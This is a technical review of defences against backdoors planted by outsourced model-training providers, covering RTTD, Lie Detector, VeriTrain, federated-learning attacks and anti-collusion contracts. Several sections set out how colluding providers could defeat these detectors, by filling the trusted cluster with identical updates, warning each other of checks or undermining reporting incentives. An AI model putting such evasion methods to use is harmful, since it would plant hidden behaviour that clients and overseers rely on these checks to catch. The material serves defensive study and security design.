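Jia and colleagues varied the number of servers and looked for the smallest honest share that kept accuracy above 95%. The share was 75% with 8 servers and 27.3% with 22, which is six honest servers in both cases. With 22 servers, the dishonest ones can therefore outnumber the honest ones 16 to 6, as long as their backdoors all differ.

The minimum comes from the statistical test. With h honest servers, the client compares h − 1 distances with a cluster of h(h − 1)/2 distances. Even if the two sets don't overlap, the p-value is at least 2 divided by the number of ways to choose h − 1 distances from the two sets combined.

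| Honest servers | Distances in the cluster | Distances tested | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 0.0000003 |

With four honest servers or fewer, the test cannot reach the threshold of 0.01, however obvious the backdoor. With five honest servers, it can reach it only if the two sets are almost completely separate. Jia and colleagues got p-values of 0.2 for backdoored models in their experiment with five servers, which is the lowest value possible with three honest servers.

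For such small groups, Jia and colleagues use a substitute test based on the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The client calculates how far each tested distance lies from the middle of the cluster, in units of this spread. It then compares the third quartile of these values with the largest value inside the cluster. This test classified every server correctly when there were at least five servers. The BERT experiment presumably used it too, since the main test could not have flagged any server there. Jia and colleagues say they chose the third quartile because it worked on their data, so they can't promise that it will work elsewhere.

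With three servers, two of them honest, there is only one distance between honest models, so these distances no longer form a cluster. The other two distances are each between an honest model and a backdoored one. A single distance has zero variance, so all three tie in the search for the stretch with the smallest variance. The client can instead send the same job to each server several times. Five jobs per server give 15 models, ten of them honest, and with these RTTD identified the dishonest server. However, the dishonest server then supplies five models with the same backdoor, which breaks the assumption that all backdoors differ.

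The paper concludes that RTTD works with three or more servers "while not all of them are malicious". This condition is too weak, because if only one of three servers is honest, there are no two honest models to compare. Elsewhere, the paper says that the method would fail with fewer than two honest servers.

### Why two providers leave the blame open

With two providers, A and B, the client has only the distance between them. That distance is the same in both directions, so the client can't use it to tell which provider cheated. The client also has no distance between an honest pair to compare it with.

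If the client sends each provider the same job five times, it can measure 10 distances between pairs of A's models, 10 between pairs of B's, and 25 between a model from A and a model from B. If those 25 are much larger than the other 20, the providers probably did different things, and the client can tell this without needing a threshold from another source. It still doesn't know which of them followed the instructions.

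RTTD's rule could lead the client to trust a dishonest provider. If B is dishonest, it can train one backdoored model and return it five times. The distances among B's copies are then all zero, so they form the tightest cluster, and the client takes B for the honest provider. A's models, which differ slightly because A trained five times, fail the test with a p-value of 0.002. The client could reject exact duplicates, but B can avoid them by training its backdoored model five times with different random seeds.

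To assign blame, the client needs other evidence, such as Lie Detector's fine-tuning test or, if both providers worked reproducibly, a referee's check of the disputed step. With RTTD, the client can also have someone it trusts repeat the disputed sub-run. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this would mean repeating 2,000 steps, about a fortieth of the training.

### Checking one provider against known good training

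A client can also compare each provider's training with training it already knows to be honest. Jia and colleagues suggest vetting a provider before hiring it by running RTTD on a practice job, which may use synthetic data. Berta and colleagues' mystery shopping is a more developed version of this idea. An authority that uses its own reference models doesn't have to assume that other providers are honest or act separately.

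Berta and colleagues used 14 clean and 14 poisoned reference models. On CIFAR-10, comparing the models' outputs on ordinary test images correctly classified 93% of models as clean or poisoned. This rose to 100% when the authority ordered adversarial training, which makes a model resist small changes to its input. K-Arm, a method that searches for triggers, correctly classified 68% of the normally trained models and about 50% of the adversarially trained ones, which is no better than guessing.

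Providers who knew the method were harder to catch. In a test on 50 models, 15 came from providers that had trained a backdoored model to imitate a clean one. With 28 reference models, ordinary test images gave about 70% accuracy, while images that the authority generated from the suspect model itself to bring out unusual behaviour gave 84%. Using 180 reference models raised accuracy only to 86%. The gain from generated images suggests that Zest might also benefit from reference images generated from the suspect model.

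A provider can pass vetting by behaving well when it suspects a test, then cheat on the next job. The authority must therefore keep its practice task secret. RTTD tests the real job, so the primary server can't use this trick as easily.

Other methods check a single provider while it trains. *VeriML* requires cryptographic proofs of randomly chosen training steps. *VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) checks for anomalies in how the weights change from one epoch to the next. Its verifier runs on the provider's machine, inside a protected area of the processor that the provider cannot alter. The client therefore has to trust the chip's manufacturer but does not need a second provider.

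VeriTrain targets a lazy trainer, who stops after 10 of 100 epochs and invents the rest, or passes off the weights of some other model. It applies two tests:

- A small neural network learns to compress and reconstruct weight changes from genuine training. It reconstructs copied or random changes badly.
- A statistical test checks whether each weight fluctuates as it does in real training. This catches a trainer who continues the first ten epochs with smooth curves.

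In one set of trials, the second test clearly separated honest runs from invented ones. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern as genuine training, honest runs averaged below 0.08 and invented ones at least 0.25. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the first test. The attacker could pass that test but still failed the second. They did not try to pass both at once. The models were small. The smallest had 8,193 trainable weights and the others roughly ten times as many, and the checks took about four minutes.

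Zhang and colleagues exclude backdoors from VeriTrain's goals, arguing that planting one takes more effort than a lazy trainer wants to spend. A provider that trains on poisoned data for all 100 epochs would probably pass VeriTrain's verification, because it does all the work it was paid for and its weights fluctuate as they would in any real training.

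## How detection changes when the providers collude

One experiment on RTTD comes close to testing collusion directly. Jia and colleagues gave each of three providers the same job five times, and the one dishonest provider returned the same backdoored model every time. To the client, this looks like 15 servers, ten of them honest and five colluding.

The preprint by Wang and colleagues reports no test of two backdoored models. We can only infer from the published algorithms how collusion would affect detection by Lie Detector, or by RTTD with other numbers of colluders.

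### Fifteen models, five of them identical

Of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, 45 consisted of two honest models, 50 of an honest model and a backdoored one, and 10 of two copies of the backdoored model. The copies were closer to each other than honest models are. RTTD still identified the dishonest provider, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the honest majority. They warn that the method could make many mistakes if at least half the servers were dishonest. When the servers don't collude, six honest ones out of 15 are enough.

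An honest majority may not be enough, because the result also depends on r, the minimum share of servers that the client assumes are honest. RTTD looks for the tightest cluster of distances of the size that this many honest servers would produce. Jia and colleagues don't state which r they used in this test. If the client assumed ten honest servers, RTTD looked for a cluster of 45 distances, and the copies had only ten tiny distances between them. If a more cautious client had assumed only five honest servers, RTTD would have looked for a cluster of ten, selected those ten tiny distances, and classified the copies as the honest models.

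The 50 mixed distances are a second danger. They also formed a cluster, because every mixed pair includes a copy of the same backdoored model. If that cluster had been tighter than the honest one, the client would have used 45 of the mixed distances as its standard of honesty. Each backdoored copy would then have passed, because it has ten such distances. This didn't happen in the experiment, but the algorithm doesn't rule it out.

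### How many colluders can take over the cluster

In the larger example from before, with 16 servers and r = 0.5, the client looks for a cluster of 28 distances. If eight servers return the same backdoored update, they supply 28 distances of zero. No honest group can have a smaller variance, so the client treats those zeros as typical of honest behaviour.

The client then tests each server. A colluder passes because its seven distances to its partners are all zero, which matches the cluster perfectly. An honest server has no zero distances, and its best seven don't overlap with the cluster. The p-value is about 0.0000003, so the client concludes that the honest server cheated, and RTTD gets all 16 verdicts wrong.

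The colluders can fill the cluster once there are at least as many of them as the minimum number of honest servers the client assumes, so a lower minimum lets fewer colluders do it.

| Honest servers the client assumes, out of 16 | Colluders needed | Servers that are really honest | RTTD's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (r = 0.5) | 8 | 8 | Colluders pass, honest servers fail |
| 6 (r = 0.375) | 6 | 10 | Colluders pass, honest servers fail |
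| 5 (r = 0.3125) | 5 | 11 | Colluders pass, honest servers fail |
| 4 (r = 0.25) | 4 | 12 | All 16 servers pass |

The last row differs because the statistical test can't reach its threshold when the client assumes only four honest servers. The client therefore accuses no server, and accepts the backdoored update if the primary server is one of the four colluders.

In every row, the client's assumption is true because there are at least r honest servers. A low r looks cautious if the dishonest servers act separately, at least while the statistical test can still reach its threshold, but it helps colluders fill the cluster. To prevent that, r must be greater than the number of colluders, but it can't exceed the number of honest servers. With nine honest servers and seven colluders, r must be eight or nine, and the client doesn't know how many servers are honest or how many collude.

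A client with two providers has no such choice, because if both collude, the comparison includes no honest model, whatever the value of r.

### Are identical updates suspicious?

The client might detect collusion by noticing that eight updates are identical. Jia and colleagues gave each simulated server a different random seed, and under those conditions honest models are never exactly the same. A client could therefore reject exact copies, or any pair of models much closer than two honest runs should be.

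Checking whether the two returned models are exact copies is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and catches the laziest form of collusion. But the client must ask the providers to use different seeds. Otherwise, two honest providers with the same software and type of GPU could return exact copies if the client fixed everything else.

The colluders can also avoid exact copies by training separately on the same poisoned data. Their models would then differ through ordinary randomness, as the honest models do. With eight servers on each side, each group would produce a cluster of 28 pairwise distances, and RTTD would trust the cluster with the smaller variance. Nobody has measured which one that would usually be. A rule against models that are too similar would do little to distinguish the two groups, since both would show normal variation.

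The client would still see two groups of servers with a gap between them, whereas honest servers should form one group. RTTD's published rule uses this pattern to judge each server and may blame the wrong ones. Under a more modest rule, the client would stop the training whenever the servers clearly split and have someone it trusts repeat the sub-run. This rule doesn't need an honest majority. In principle, one honest server is enough to create a visible disagreement, provided that the distance the client uses responds to the backdoor.

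However, the rule lets one dishonest server halt the job by returning nonsense. It also doesn't help when every provider colludes, since all the models then belong to one group. With two providers, this requires only two to collude, compared with all 16 when there are 16.

In an appendix, Jia and colleagues describe another version of RTTD that doesn't need the backdoors to differ. The client searches each model for possible triggers, averages their size over all classes, and looks for models whose average is far from the median. Colluding models would stand out together if they were a minority. In a test with 30 clean and 15 backdoored models, this version detected several attacks but missed backdoors that the attacker had trained with a lower learning rate. Jia and colleagues recommend the distance-based version for that reason. The client therefore has to choose between the distance-based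 version, which is weak against collusion, and the trigger-size version, which a single careful attacker can evade.

### Colluders can warn each other

Collusion also threatens RTTD in a way that doesn't depend on clusters. The client repeats only some of the sub-runs, and the primary server isn't supposed to know which. In the published procedure, the client sends a chosen sub-run to all the servers when it begins, so any one of the other servers can tell the primary server that a check is under way.

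The primary server then trains honestly until the check is over and plants its backdoor in a sub-run that nobody repeats. Every returned model is normal, so every server passes. The informant has trained correctly too, so comparing updates could not expose it. This takes only one informant among the 15 other servers, a much smaller conspiracy than those in the table.

The client can largely prevent this by waiting until the primary server has returned its weights before sending the same sub-run to anyone else, so that any warning comes too late. The primary server can start the next sub-run in the meantime, although the client will have to discard that work if the check fails. The client should also decide whether to check each sub-run independently of the others. If it plans exactly four checks and the informant has counted four, the primary server knows that the rest of the training will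 not be checked.

With these changes, a colluding group has to report the same backdoored update from every server that receives the sub-run. Otherwise, an honest server's result will differ from theirs.

### Lie Detector with two backdoored models

If the two providers plant different backdoors, Lie Detector's search for disagreement should still work. Suppose provider A's trigger makes its model classify any picture as a cat, and provider B's makes its model classify any picture as a dog. The search with "cat" as its target should find A's trigger, because that trigger affects A's model but not B's. The search with "dog" as its target should find B's trigger for the same reason.

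If both backdoors have the same target class, a single search returns only one trigger, say A's. The fine-tuning test then flags A's model because the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. B's model hardly reacted to A's trigger before fine-tuning, so the success rate on that model can't fall much and it appears clean. A client that stopped there would reject one backdoored model and use the other. Before trusting B's model, the client should search again with the first trigger excluded.

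Comparing the two models is less effective when they share both trigger and target. In the extreme case, where the models are copies of the same file, centered kernel alignment (CKA) is exactly 1 on every input, with or without a trigger. The CKA loss is then zero for every mask and pattern the client tries, so it cannot guide the search.

The CKA between two models trained separately with the same backdoor is harder to predict. Both have learned the same pair of tasks, so we expect their CKA on triggered images to be higher than the 0.427 that Wang and colleagues measured for backdoored ResNet-18 models at layer 4. But CKA ignores scale, so this isn't certain. Suppose again that each model represents a picture by one number, and that the trigger makes both models classify four pictures as cats. Model 1 gives them 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, and model 2 gives them 10.0, 10.1, 10.0 and 9.9. CKA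 is 0 even though the models agree on every label, because subtracting each model's average leaves only small differences, which happen to be uncorrelated.

If real models behaved like this, CKA would still react to the shared trigger, and the client could detect the backdoor. If the remaining differences still reflected the content of the pictures, CKA would stay high and the client would lose that signal. Wang and colleagues could settle this with little extra work, because they trained 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models for each attack. If the trigger was the same each time, those models would form 190 pairs per attack.

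If CKA does stay high, comparing the models makes the trigger harder to find. The CKA loss pushes the search toward disagreement between the models, and so away from the real trigger, where they agree. The search is then more likely to end at some ordinary weakness of one model, which the fine-tuning test classifies as harmless, so the client concludes that both models are clean.

The loss formula as printed in the preprint might work better when the providers collude. With a positive weight on the CKA loss, it favours triggers on which the models agree, which is wrong when only one model is backdoored but right when both share a backdoor. A client worried about collusion could run the search twice, once with each sign of the weight. The search for agreement would probably also find harmless patterns, since an image that fools one honestly trained classifier often fools another, and the client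 would need the fine-tuning test to distinguish these from backdoors.

### What is left when the comparison fails

The output loss and the fine-tuning test don't need a second model. A client can run both on each model with the CKA loss switched off, so collusion doesn't affect the result.

How well single-model detectors work depends on the backdoor. The better ones found most of the backdoors in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but those backdoors weren't designed to evade them. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that attackers are harder to catch when they change how intensely they train the backdoor. The undetectable constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues would bring the detection rate close to zero.

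Two providers that have made the effort to collude probably also know how the client inspects models, so the less favourable detection results are a better guide to how well inspection would work against them.

### Coordinated attackers in federated learning

Researchers have studied cooperating attackers much more in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some participants. Each trains it on its own private data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates, often by averaging them. Dishonest participants try to plant a backdoor in the combined model without being detected.

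Many defences in this field make assumptions similar to RTTD's. *Power to the Clients* (2025) explains that colluding participants can overwhelm rules that assume a limited number of attackers, and can together do serious damage while each stays close to normal. Some also behave well for a while to build up a reputation, and vetting a provider with a practice job is vulnerable to the same tactic.

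The best-known coordinated attack is the distributed backdoor attack, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020. The attackers divide a trigger into pieces, and each trains on only one piece. The combined model then responds to the whole trigger. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), this attack succeeded more often than attacks in which every participant used the same trigger, and was harder to notice.

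However, *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) points out that splitting the work dilutes the attack, and cites a finding that the attackers need more poisoned examples to keep the success rate high. The extra poison can become visible when the server combines the updates. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) likewise notes that too many pieces leave each one too small to work well, and proposes giving the attackers different combinations of pieces instead.

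These results are compatible if the successful distributed attacks used more poison in total, but it is then hard to tell how much the coordination itself contributed. An attack with four participants differs from an attack with one in both the division of the trigger and the number of attackers. *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed backdoors, tries to separate these two effects, using attacks by single participants for comparison.

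In *Poisoning with Cerberus*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023) jointly tuned the trigger and the attackers' updates so that each poisoned model stayed close to what honest training would have produced. They tested the attack on three datasets against 13 defences and report that it evaded a wide range of them. This conflicts with RTTD's assumption that a backdoored update will be far from an honest one, though the defences they tested had to cope with participants whose data differed.

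The clearest numbers come from *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which tested defences against an attacker with full information who adapts to each of them.

| Dishonest participants, out of 20 | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Most of the defences fail |
| 4 | Multi-Metrics, one of the most resistant defences, also fails |
| 8 | Attack success rate near 100% in the worst case, with high accuracy on ordinary inputs |

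Where one attacker among 20 participants was enough to break the defence, coordination played no part. Having more attackers did matter for Multi-Metrics, but the figures don't show whether four attackers acting separately would have been as effective as four acting together.

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) reports an attack with an even smaller share of compromised participants, 0.5%. The attack succeeded 86.12% of the time on average among the most affected quarter of the honest participants. That average leaves out the other three quarters, and susceptibility varied a great deal between participants. The honest participants in this setting also held very different data from one another.

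### How far this resembles two providers

The main reason not to apply these percentages to outsourced training is probably that participants in federated learning train on their own private data. If one holds a hospital's records and another a shop's, their honest updates can differ enough to make a poisoned one hard to detect. In RTTD, every provider receives the same data and starting weights, so honest updates stay close together and a small group of colluders should be easier to spot.

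The central server also merges the updates, so attackers can each contribute part of a backdoor. A client with two providers usually keeps only one model and would discard any part of the backdoor in the other, so colluding providers would have little reason to split a backdoor between them.

In other respects, the two providers have an advantage. The colluding participants in *ADCA* (2026), an attack on federated learning without labels, control their own training but don't know how the server combines updates or what the honest participants send. Colluding providers know the client's whole order and can read the published detection methods. They are also the only providers, while even the eight attackers in *Hammer and Anvil* faced 12 honest participants.

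A defence can look reliable against attackers who act separately but fail against attackers who plan together and know how it works. RTTD's detection rate was measured on eight unrelated attacks, and Lie Detector's on attacks designed before it existed, so neither rate is much evidence of how well these defences would catch colluding providers who try to evade them.

### Using both models at once

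A client that has paid for two models can keep both running and compare their answers on every real input. This has an advantage over searching for a trigger beforehand, because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to submit a triggered input. If the other model is clean, their answers will differ on that input.

Averaging the two models' answers is a poor way to combine them, because a backdoored model can outweigh an honest one. Suppose an honest model gives a sign with a sticker a 95% probability of being a stop sign and 3% of being a speed limit sign, while a backdoored model gives 2% and 97%. The averages are 48.5% for "stop" and 50% for "speed limit", so the system picks the attacker's answer. Two models that disagree cannot form a majority, and averaging favors the more confident one. It is safer to let a person decide whenever the models disagree.

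That rule works with one honest provider, and it works when two dishonest providers use unrelated backdoors, since each trigger affects only one of the models. It would even detect the signature backdoor, which the client can't find beforehand by querying the models. It fails when both models have the same trigger and target, because both then give the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

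Comparing the two providers' models is less useful when honestly trained models often disagree. Two digit classifiers that are each 99.5% accurate disagree on at most 1% of digits. Two of Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, each 91.8% accurate, could disagree on up to 16.4% of images, which may be too many for a person to review.

The client could also merge the two models by averaging their weights. This makes sense mainly when both providers fine-tuned the same base model, because the neurons in the two models then still correspond. The merged model contains half of each provider's changes. If only one provider planted a backdoor, merging weakens it, and researchers have tried merging as a remedy for backdoored models. If both providers changed the weights in the same way to plant the same backdoor, the merged model contains that change at full strength.

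Federated learning is a long series of such mergers, so it gives some idea of how well dilution protects a model. A plain average over 20 participants reduces one attacker's change to a twentieth, but *Hammer and Anvil* found that one or two attackers could still defeat most defences. Those attackers can push in the same direction every round and adapt to the defence. Merging two finished models happens only once, so a backdoor from one provider has less opportunity to build up, but it starts at half strength instead of a twentieth.

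### The overall chance of detection

A client wants to know how likely it is to catch an attack without knowing whether the providers collude. Let c be the chance that the providers collude, given that there is an attack. Let d be the chance of detecting the attack if they don't collude, and d₀ the chance if they do. The overall chance is

(1 − c) · d + c · d₀.

With d = 0.95, d₀ = 0 and c = 0.1, the overall probability of detection is 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855. Collusion raises the chance of missing an attack from 5% to 14.5%, and more than two thirds of the missed attacks involve collusion. Perfect detection of independent attackers would raise the overall probability only to 0.9.

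The table shows how the result depends on c and d₀ when d stays at 0.95.

| Chance of collusion, given an attack (c) | Overall detection if d₀ = 0 | Overall detection if d₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% | 91% |
| 30% | 67% | 82% |
| 50% | 48% | 73% |

If collusion is rare, the detector's performance under collusion has little effect on the overall detection rate. If c is 30%, a test of each model alone that finds half of the shared backdoors adds 15 percentage points to that rate, three times as much as raising d to 100% would add when c is zero.

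Adding a second provider can reduce the client's chance of detecting a backdoor if the client relies only on comparing the two models. On LLaVA with the Flickr-30K images, SEER detected 80% of the backdoors using one model, and Lie Detector detected 90% using two. If Lie Detector found no backdoors when the providers colluded, its overall rate would fall below SEER's once c exceeded about 11%. The client can avoid this by also testing each model separately, whatever the comparison finds. The client should then do at least as well as with one provider, apart from additional false alarms.

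In this calculation, collusion means anything that puts matching backdoors in both models, so c should also include common causes such as a poisoned dataset that both providers used. Colluders who choose clearly different backdoors belong in d instead, unless they also warn each other about checks. If a client using RTTD gets the verdicts backwards, it may drop its honest providers and give the next job to the dishonest ones, a further harm that the formula leaves out.

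It is also easy to underestimate c, because it is a share of attacks, not of all jobs. Suppose that out of 100,000 jobs, 1,000 involve one dishonest provider and 100 involve a colluding pair. Collusion affects only one job in 1,000, but c is about 9%. With d = 0.95 and d₀ = 0, the client misses 150 attacks: 50 by single providers and all 100 by colluding pairs.

Suppose the check becomes well known and nine in ten of the single attackers give up, while the colluding pairs carry on. That leaves 100 of each, so c rises to 50% and the overall detection rate falls to 47.5%. The number of missed attacks also falls, from 150 to 105. A low detection rate can therefore mean that the check has already deterred the attackers it usually catches.

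## Economic models of collusion and contracts against it

Two self-interested providers will collude if both earn more by colluding than by working honestly, and if each can rely on the other to keep to the plan. The client can influence both conditions through the terms it offers.

In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed contract terms against collusion for a client that gives the same computation to two cloud companies and compares the results. In their model, a provider is tempted to skip the work because making up a plausible result costs it nothing. A trusted arbiter can repeat the computation, but it charges more than the two providers together, so the client calls it only when something looks wrong.

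The contracts depend on four amounts. The numbers here are invented to make the payoffs concrete:

- w = 100 is the fee that the client pays each provider.
- c = 80 is what the work costs a provider.
- a = 250 is the arbiter's charge.
- D = 400 is the deposit that each provider pays before it starts.

### A contract that makes honesty pay

Under the Prisoner's contract, the client pays both fees and returns both deposits if the results match. If they differ, the arbiter repeats the work, and any provider with a wrong result loses its deposit. If only one provider was right, it gets its fee, its own deposit and a bonus of D − a, the other provider's deposit minus the arbiter's charge.

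| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | In numbers (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both return the correct result | w − c | w − c | 20 / 20 |
| A is correct, B is wrong | w − c + D − a | −D | 170 / −400 |
| Both return the agreed wrong result | w | w | 100 / 100 |
| Both are wrong in different ways | −D | −D | −400 / −400 |

If A expects B to be honest, A earns 20 by doing the work and loses 400 by cheating. If A expects B to return the agreed wrong result, A earns 100 by returning it too, but 170 by secretly doing the work. Honest work is A's best choice in both cases, and the same is true for B. This holds whenever the deposit D is greater than c + a, which is 330 in the example.

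Each provider would get 100 instead of 20 if both colluded, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the contract is named after it.

### A contract that makes collusion pay

The providers can escape the dilemma if they can bind themselves to collude. No court would enforce an agreement to cheat a client, but a smart contract could, because it is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. In what Dong and colleagues call the Colluder's contract, the provider that starts the conspiracy (the leader) pays the other (the follower) a bribe b. Each provider also puts down a deposit t, which it forfeits to the other if it alone breaks the agreement.

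The bribe has to be smaller than c, or the leader would do better working honestly. The deposit has to satisfy

t > w − c + 2D − a − b.

With a bribe of 30, t must exceed 540. If t is 600 and both providers keep to the plan, the leader earns 70 and the follower 130. A follower that secretly returns the correct result still gets 170 from the client but forfeits 600 to the leader, a net loss of 430. Dong and colleagues prove that two rational providers will now collude.

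Their condition makes keeping to the plan the best choice whatever the other provider does. Colluders who expect each other to comply could use a much smaller t. In the example, any t above 70 makes betrayal unprofitable for them.

### A contract that makes reporting pay

The client could offer a bigger bonus for honesty, but the providers could then raise t, and so on without end. Dong and colleagues instead propose the Traitor's contract, which pays a provider to report the conspiracy while appearing to go along with it.

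1. The follower waits until the leader has signed the Colluder's contract.
2. It reports the plan to the client and signs the Traitor's contract. It pays in 250, the arbiter's charge, which it loses if the report is false.
3. It signs the Colluder's contract and returns the agreed wrong result, so it collects the bribe and gets t back.
4. It also gives the client the correct result under the Traitor's contract.

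The client then calls the arbiter, who finds both official results wrong. Both providers lose their deposits of 400, but the client pays the reporter w + 2D − a, or 650, and returns the 250. Counting the bribe and the cost of the work, the reporter ends up with 200, compared with 130 for keeping quiet. The leader loses 430. The client collects 800 in deposits and pays out 900, so the correct result costs it one fee.

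A leader who foresees this never proposes the conspiracy. An honest provider has no reason to make a false report, which would turn its profit of 20 into a loss of 230. With all three contracts available, the game has a unique sequential equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every choice is the best one when a provider makes it. In this equilibrium, both providers do the work. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) reuses the Traitor's contract in a setting where parties find the entries common to their private lists.

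The proof covers only the version of the Colluder's contract in the paper. Dong and colleagues argue that a counter-contract would be pointless because, once the arbiter steps in, a provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. That is true of the client's payments, but the colluders can add their own. Suppose their contract destroyed both deposits of 600 whenever the client called the arbiter after receiving matching results. The contract could detect the call because it appears on the blockchain. A reporter would then lose 400 instead of gaining 200, so keeping quiet would again be the better choice. The client would have to offer a larger reward, which would restart the bidding war that the Traitor's contract was supposed to end.

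### What the contracts cost to run

Dong and colleagues ran their contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The Prisoner's contract cost $0.65 in transaction fees without a dispute and $0.88 with one. The Traitor's contract cost $0.53, and the Colluder's contract cost $0.42. These figures are based on a price of $87.32 for one unit of Ethereum's currency and exclude the cost of the computation itself.

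The deposits are a heavier burden. In the example, each provider ties up 400 to earn a profit of 20, and a provider with many clients would need a large cash reserve. A cheaper arbiter, such as the referee in refereed delegation, would allow smaller deposits, because D only has to exceed c + a. If a were 5, a deposit of 86 would be enough.

The Traitor's contract would in turn help a referee deal with collusion. When both providers return the same wrong result, the reporter's correct result would give the referee a disagreement to investigate. Dong and colleagues assume the task is deterministic, as refereed delegation does.

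### Whether a second provider is worth its fee

Cheating to avoid computation does happen. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes a modified program for SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search for signals from extraterrestrial life. The program did no computation and returned bogus results, even though volunteers could gain only a higher place on a leaderboard by cheating.

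In one model, a provider whose cheating the client catches with probability p will work honestly if the fine is at least (1 − p)/p times the fee. If p is 10%, the fine must be nine times the fee. Hiring two providers and checking only when they disagree raises p, but it leaves two stable outcomes, one in which both work honestly and one in which both cheat in the same way. A bounty for the provider that exposes the other removes the second outcome. If a made-up result is almost never correct by luck, a bounty about as large as the normal fee is enough.

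Khouzani, Pham and Cid (2014), in *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion*, asked when a second provider is worth paying for. In their model, the client can audit results itself and can collect fines only up to a limit. If the providers can't communicate, hiring two is better when that limit is high, because the client needs to duplicate only a few jobs at random. If they can coordinate their answers and the client offers no bounty, the best contract never uses a second provider, because two colluders act like one and the client may as well hire one and audit it just as often.

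Bounties can make the second provider worthwhile again, but only when fines are low. Suppose the work costs 80, an audit costs 250, and the client pays each provider exactly its costs.

| Largest enforceable fine | One provider with random audits | Two providers with a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 191 (audits 44% of jobs) | 160 |
| 170 | 160 (audits 32% of jobs) | 160 |
| 400 | 122 (audits 17% of jobs) | 160 |

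A client with two providers must be able to carry out enough audits to make the bounty credible, but it never has to audit if both are honest, whereas a client with one provider does have to audit. In this model, a client that can hold a deposit of 400, as in the Prisoner's contract, would do better to spend the second provider's fee on auditing the first. This assumes that an audit always detects a wrong result, which is reasonable when the audit repeats the computation but not when it searches a finished model for backdoors.

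Khouzani and colleagues also assume that colluders can't make binding promises, but the Colluder's contract makes such promises binding. They note that colluders might stage a betrayal and share the bounty. This wouldn't pay under Dong and colleagues' contracts, because the reward comes out of the partner's deposit. In the example, a staged betrayal would cost the pair 230 in total.

### Proving that someone colluded

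A reward for reporting works only if the reporter can prove its case. Cryptographers have studied this problem in secret sharing, which splits a secret among several holders so that no small group can recover it. The holders could still recover it illegally by pooling their shares. In a scheme by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), any holder that took part can prove the collusion to an outside judge, so each colluder risks being reported by the others. Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, design further deterrents for self-interested and malicious holders. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) generalise the idea to other protocols in which one colluder can submit a cryptographic proof against the rest.

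These guarantees depend on distrust among the conspirators. According to a notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), the 2024 scheme works as long as there is no large coalition whose members trust each other. Two training brands with the same owner would be such a coalition.

The proofs also concern a secret handed out under the protocol. Two providers planning a backdoor would invent their own trigger, so the scheme would not give either of them a proof. The reporter could still hand over the trigger, and the client could test it on both models in minutes. If it works on the other provider's model, that is strong evidence but not proof, because clean models have weaknesses too. A dishonest provider could search a rival's clean model for an adversarial pattern, present it as a planted trigger and claim the reward. Before paying, the arbiter would have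 to distinguish a planted trigger from such a pattern or show that the rival's training departed from its instructions.

### Deposits in markets for verified training

Recent designs for training on other people's computers also rely on deposits, but they differ in what makes a provider lose its deposit. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee checks randomly chosen stretches of the training, and the provider loses money if any of them fails. Honest training is the better choice if the chance of detection is above a threshold. In *PoGO* (2025), verifiers vote on whether to accept the result, and their votes are weighted by the money they have staked. Colluders need more than a third or more than half of the total stake, depending on the rules, to get a false result accepted.

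*DeRelayL* (2026) returns the deposit if the model does well on test data. A backdoored model would pass this test. The paper also lists collusion between the trainer, the verifier and the publisher of the test data as a threat.

*SEDULity* (2025) calculates when a trainer profits from doing only part of the work, assuming that the skipped part takes no time and costs no money. A provider that plants a backdoor may still do all the work, in which case this calculation doesn't apply. Arun and colleagues say that Verde needs trainers who are unlikely to collude or to use the same data centre, and a way to pay them for defending honest results in disputes, but they leave open how that payment would work.

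### How large a deposit would deter a backdoor

In most of these models, a cheating provider gains at most the cost of the work it skips. The gain from a backdoor comes from outside the contract, for instance from selling fraudulent loan approvals, and can be many times the fee. Dong and colleagues exclude outside bribes from their analysis but suggest raising the deposit to cover any additional gain.

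Let G be the gain from a backdoor that goes undetected and q the chance that the client catches it before anyone uses it. Cheating is unprofitable on average if (1 − q)G − qD < 0, so the deposit must satisfy

D > (1 − q)G / q.

*EigenAI* (2026), a design for checking the answers of finished models, uses the same condition. As an illustration with an invented gain of $500,000:

| Chance of catching the backdoor (q) | The deposit must exceed |
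|---|---|
| 5% | $9.5 million |
| 30% | $1.17 million |
| 50% | $500,000 |
| 90% | $56,000 |

At q = 0.3, a provider doing a small $50,000 training job would have to deposit more than 23 times its fee. The formula leaves out the fee, which the provider would also lose if caught, but subtracting $50,000 from the deposit changes little. If the attacker can use the backdoor before the client finds it, detection no longer cancels the gain, and the deposit must exceed G/q, or $1.67 million.

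Few small providers could pay such deposits, and a fine larger than a company can pay deters it no more than losing all its assets would.

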